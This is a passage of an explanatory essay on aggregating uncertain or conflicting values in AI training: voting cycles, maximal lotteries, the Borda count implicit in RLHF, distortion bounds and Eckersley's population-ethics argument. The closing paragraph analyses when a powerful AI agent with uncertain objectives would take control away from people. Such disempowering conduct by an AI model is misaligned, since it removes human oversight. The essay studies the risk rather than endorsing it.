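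The philosopher Stefan Riedener takes this approach to uncertainty about moral theories. He derives comparisons of amounts of value across theories from a ranking of options under uncertainty about which theory is true, rather than assuming beforehand that we can make them.

David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas apply a similar idea to people. They begin with one ranking of lotteries over individuals' situations, including comparisons between different people's situations. To compare two policies for a society, they imagine having an equal chance of being each of its members under each policy, and use the starting ranking to compare the two resulting lotteries. That ranking doesn't have to be complete, continuous or independent, so their method also covers people with gaps in their preferences and the cautious traveller who puts safety before speed.

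Of the remedies so far, this one fits best with specifying values by comparisons, because it requires only further comparisons. But someone has to make them, and the traveller may be able to if she was once afraid of flying and has got over it. For two strangers or two moral theories, any such comparison is itself a value judgement, and people will disagree about it.

If the designer is unsure of the answer, the problem of scale returns. Suppose she thinks the second row's correct multiplier is equally likely to be 1 or 0.05. The average multiplier is 0.525, which is above 0.15, so she chooses the train. But she could instead have kept the second row fixed and multiplied the first by 1 or 20, for an average of 10.5. The plane then scores 6.30 and the train 5.67 + 0.40 = 6.07, so she chooses the plane.

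### Voting on pairs of outcomes

The assistant could also avoid scales by voting. It weights each hypothesis's vote by its probability and checks which of two outcomes gets more support. The plane beats both the train and the coach by 0.6 to 0.4, so it wins.

This result doesn't depend on the multiplier, because the vote ignores strength of preference. On the first hypothesis, the traveller is indifferent between the train and a lottery with a 0.9 chance of the plane and a 0.1 chance of the coach, so she loses little by taking the train instead of the plane. If her threshold were 0.01 instead of 0.9, the vote would be the same. Any hypothesis with a probability above one half decides every vote.

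With three hypotheses, voting can produce a cycle. Suppose the traveller may also want to save money, and the coach is cheapest and the train most expensive:

| Value hypothesis | Probability | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| She wants speed | 0.40 | plane, train, coach |
| She fears flying | 0.35 | train, coach, plane |
| She wants to save money | 0.25 | coach, plane, train |

The plane beats the train by 0.65 to 0.35, the train beats the coach by 0.75 to 0.25, and the coach beats the plane by 0.60 to 0.40. The majority preference is therefore not transitive, even though the preferences under each hypothesis are, and every outcome loses to one of the others.

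Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives one lower bound by splitting n responses, where n is a multiple of three, into groups of three, each of which has a 17/18 chance of having no cycle. The chance of at least one cycle is then at least 1 − (17/18)^(n/3), which is about 44 per cent for thirty responses. The calculation assumes random preferences, but people agree with each other much more than that, so real cycles should be rarer.

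### Maximal lotteries

Even when a cycle leaves no best outcome, there is a best way to choose at random, called a maximal lottery. It can be defined using a game in which two players each name an outcome, and the player whose outcome has more support wins points equal to the margin. The margins here are 0.30 for the plane against the train, 0.50 for the train against the coach and 0.20 for the coach against the plane. A player who uses a maximal lottery to choose which outcome to name doesn't lose on average, whatever the other player does.

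For the traveller, the maximal lottery picks the plane with probability 0.5, the train with probability 0.2 and the coach with probability 0.3. Against an opponent who always names the plane, the train loses 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 on average and the coach wins 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06, so the lottery breaks even. It also breaks even against an opponent who always names the train or always names the coach. When one outcome beats every other, the maximal lottery picks it with certainty.

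The mathematician Germain Kreweras introduced this method as a voting rule in the 1960s. Christiano reached the same idea in *Optimizing with comparisons*, on Arbital, while looking for a way to train a system on a rater's comparisons, because people find it much easier to compare two actions than to score each one. If the comparisons are transitive, it is clear what the system should aim for. If they aren't, he suggests treating them as the payoffs of a two-player game and training the system to play it. If training converges, it converges to an equilibrium of the game. He thinks this is good enough for most purposes, even if raters say only which action is better and not by how much.

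*Maximal lotteries for value learning* applies the method directly to uncertain values, with candidate utility functions as voters. In its example, a robot buys fruit for Ann, who likes only apples, only bananas or only oranges, each with probability 1/3. It can buy ten pieces of one kind or a basket with one of each. The basket wins because it has a 2/3 chance of being better for her than ten pieces of any one kind. But it gives her only one piece of fruit that she likes, while ten of any one kind would give her an average of 3.3.

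One advantage of the method for a value learner is that free information about Ann's tastes can only help the robot win. The post proves that the robot always prefers to have such information, so it also asks in the cake-or-death example. One reader objected that the robot must already know which human actions are evidence for which utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann raised this problem about behaviour in general, and changing the voting rule doesn't solve it.

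The robot doesn't maximise expected utility even when it knows Ann's utilities for certain. If all she wants is money, it prefers a 60 per cent chance of $101 to a certain $100, because the gamble leaves her richer more often than not. If both chances are halved and the two gambles are drawn separately, the $101 gamble wins 30 per cent of the time and the $100 gamble wins 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 per cent of the time. The robot's preference reverses, which violates independence. The post argues that only the robot's final goal, winning the game, has to satisfy independence. That keeps the robot consistent, but its goal then differs from Ann's, which is to have more money.

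### What a single reward function does with disagreement

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a common view in the field is that a system serving several people should satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons from many people, fit one reward function to all of them, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, and train a language model to maximise it. Fitting a single reward function combines people's rankings, even if nobody has chosen a rule for combining them.

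Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identified the rule in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who gave each answer. They proved that, with enough data, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of winning against another response chosen at random. The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule based on this count.

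*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof that a response that wins more often has a higher reward. A response's predicted average win rate increases with its reward. At the best fit, this predicted rate must equal the actual one, since otherwise we could improve the fit by raising or lowering the reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show how this can go wrong by imagining a chatbot that advises college applicants. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students in the United States. Suppose 80 per cent of customers are from richer families and lose 0.05 by reading it, while the other 20 per cent gain 1. The average gain is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, but 80 per cent of the comparisons go against the information, so the chatbot learns to leave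 it out.

No method of analysing the same comparisons could always avoid such mistakes. If the poorer students gained 0.1 instead of 1, the information would do slightly more harm than good, with an average utility of −0.02, but every customer would give the same answer as before. This is the traveller's rescaling problem again, with groups of people instead of hypotheses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with hidden context don't determine which response has the highest average utility, even with unlimited data. They also show that the problem disappears if people's utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response. Information about grants doesn't meet this condition, because people's utilities for it vary far more than their utilities for most responses.

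Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to labellers. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which labellers chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with labellers on helpfulness |
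|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model learns a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. The distribution is wide when labellers seem to disagree, and the model judges the response by the low end. This halved the rate of harmful choices and reduced helpfulness slightly, without recording which instructions each labeller had followed. But the low end is a good guide here because a harmful answer is worse than an unhelpful one. With the Pell Grant, the same method might hide the information from poorer students because richer ones find it tedious, or include it because leaving it out is a disaster for some. The outcome depends on the scale of the students' utilities.

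Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues: when rewards must be linear in a fixed set of features, the best fit to everyone's comparisons can reverse a preference that they all share. Such a reversal violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition, which a Borda count over the same responses would satisfy.

### Training by pairwise contest

Some developers train a language model to win pairwise comparisons, without using a reward function. In Nash learning from human feedback, the model learns a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that this amounts to finding a maximal lottery.

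One experiment compared RLHF with contest training by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 artificial comparisons of colours. In one population, two people in five prefer red to green and green to blue, while the other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Counting pairwise wins across all five people gives 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. The RLHF model almost always answered red, while the contest-trained model almost always answered blue, which a majority ranks first. When green was removed, RLHF also produced blue. In a population with a three-way cycle, the contest-trained model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green, apparently by chance.

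Red may be the better answer, although Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat it as a failure to respect the majority. If everyone's best colour has utility 1, their middle one t and their worst 0, the average utility is (2 + 3t)/5 for red and 3/5 for blue, so red is better if t is above 1/3. Neither method can determine whether t is that high, because both use only the order of the colours.

The effect of green is harder to defend. Green comes directly below red in everyone's ranking, just as a slightly worse copy of red would, and its presence is enough to make red win. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so a reward function may favour an answer just because the data include an inferior copy of it. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, although Halpern and colleagues note that even very close copies can change them.

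People can also gain by answering strategically under the Borda count. If the three people who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red, the counts become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Kleine Buening and colleagues have proposed a learner that is approximately proof against such manipulation.

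### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Pairwise comparisons can't identify the response with the highest average utility, so *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how far short a method can fall. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the achievable average utility.

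In their model, every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user chooses by a Bradley–Terry model of her own. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better response. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible responses. Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. RLHF, if nothing keeps the model close to a reference model, has a distortion above D but no higher than D²:

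| β | Chance of picking the better response when utilities differ by 1 | Nash learning (D) | Upper bound for RLHF (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse when users are more reliable. As in the earlier example of the distracted traveller, we can learn how strong people's preferences are only from their mistakes, and reliable users make few of them.

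The proof that no method can do better uses a population like the chatbot's customers. Suppose that β = 5 and that about 9 per cent of users get utility 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 0.04 from each ordinary response and nothing from the special one. The minority almost always choose the special response, while the majority choose an ordinary response over it only slightly more than half the time. Overall, choices between any two responses split evenly, so the comparisons don't reveal which response is special. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.09, about two and a half times that of any other.

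The gap between the methods widens when the trained policy must stay close to a reference model. Nash learning keeps the same bound, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. This happens if most comparisons involve a response that the trained model can hardly ever give. The rewards for the other responses then mainly reflect how often people prefer them to that one, and may rank them in the wrong order. If the compared pairs are chosen in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded.

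These are worst cases, so a β of 10 doesn't mean a developer should expect to lose four-fifths of the available utility. The theory also gives everyone the same β, which assumes the common scale that the traveller's two hypotheses lacked. It would count a careful reader with mild preferences as having strong ones.

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) finds bounds for utilities that are linear in a set of features. These bounds depend on the number of features, not the number of responses, so adding copies of a response doesn't weaken them.

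Asking each person more questions may help more than a better method of combining their answers. With only one comparison from each person, developers can't distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one split in half by strong opposing preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person are enough, under mild structural conditions, to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. Developers could then maximise any measure of welfare they chose.

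A system that knows something about its users can avoid part of the problem by treating them differently. If half the users want one response and half want another, any single policy satisfies half of them on average, but a system that can tell the groups apart satisfies everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm for groups that may overlap, such as young people, doctors and vegetarians. With one comparison per user, the algorithm approaches the best possible bound D for every group at once. When nearly all the members of a group share a favourite response, the group's distortion approaches 1.

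The new algorithm was tested on people's ratings of four coffees. It was trained on one simulated comparison per person and evaluated on separate ratings. In the group that did worst, the best single policy for that group would have raised the average rating by 8 per cent over the new algorithm's result and by 28 per cent over Nash learning's. Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's, whereas a policy on noise from night trains has to be the same for everyone who lives near the track.

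### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a utility function at all. His argument comes from population ethics, which studies how to compare populations of different sizes. Philosophers have found sets of principles that most people accept but that no complete, transitive ranking can satisfy. One such set, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, has four principles:

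- Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Making everyone in a population better off and adding people with lives worth living doesn't make things worse.
- For any well-off group, there is a larger worse-off group such that equality at a level just above the worse-off group's is at least as good as having both groups side by side.
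- Of two equally large populations, one is better if everyone in it is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other.

We start with the very happy population from the first principle. The second principle allows us to make its members happier and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living, without making things worse. The third then allows us to level everyone to a low welfare. Raising that level a little makes things strictly better, by the fourth principle. But lives at the new level are still barely worth living, so the first principle implies that the result is no better than the original population. These comparisons form a cycle that includes a strict improvement.

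Eckersley concludes that a system should be uncertain about its objectives. It could have a ranking with gaps, in which case at least two of the comparisons in the cycle must stay open, because transitivity would fill in a single gap from the other comparisons. Or it could give probabilities to several complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one principle in the cycle, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 1. With n + 1 principles, at least one has a probability of 1/(n + 1) or more of being violated, which is 1/4 for the four principles above.

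Eckersley recognises that the argument applies to rankings as much as to utility functions, so a designer can't escape it by specifying comparisons instead of numbers. One reply is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to build a particular choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about which one to accept.

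A stronger reply is that a system that gives probabilities to several utility functions and maximises their average, as Dewey's agent does, ranks everything by that average. The average is itself a utility function, so while the probabilities stay fixed, the system is certain to violate at least one of the principles. Uncertainty makes a difference only if the system also has a different rule for acting. Eckersley suggests some, such as taking the action most likely to be best if it leads by a clear margin, and otherwise asking a human. That is a good rule when someone is available to ask and waiting does little harm. But a hospital with one free bed and two patients has to choose between them, and Eckersley admits that any rule will sometimes violate the principles, if only through inaction. He hopes to avoid a system that violates the same principle every time.

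He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower people unless those people threaten a wide range of objectives. Harsanyi's Pareto condition gives a reason to doubt this. If taking control away from people would raise every one of an agent's candidate utility functions, it would also raise any weighted sum of them. Uncertainty restrains such an agent only if people's loss of control is bad according to at least one candidate, and how much it restrains the agent depends on that candidate's probability and scale.
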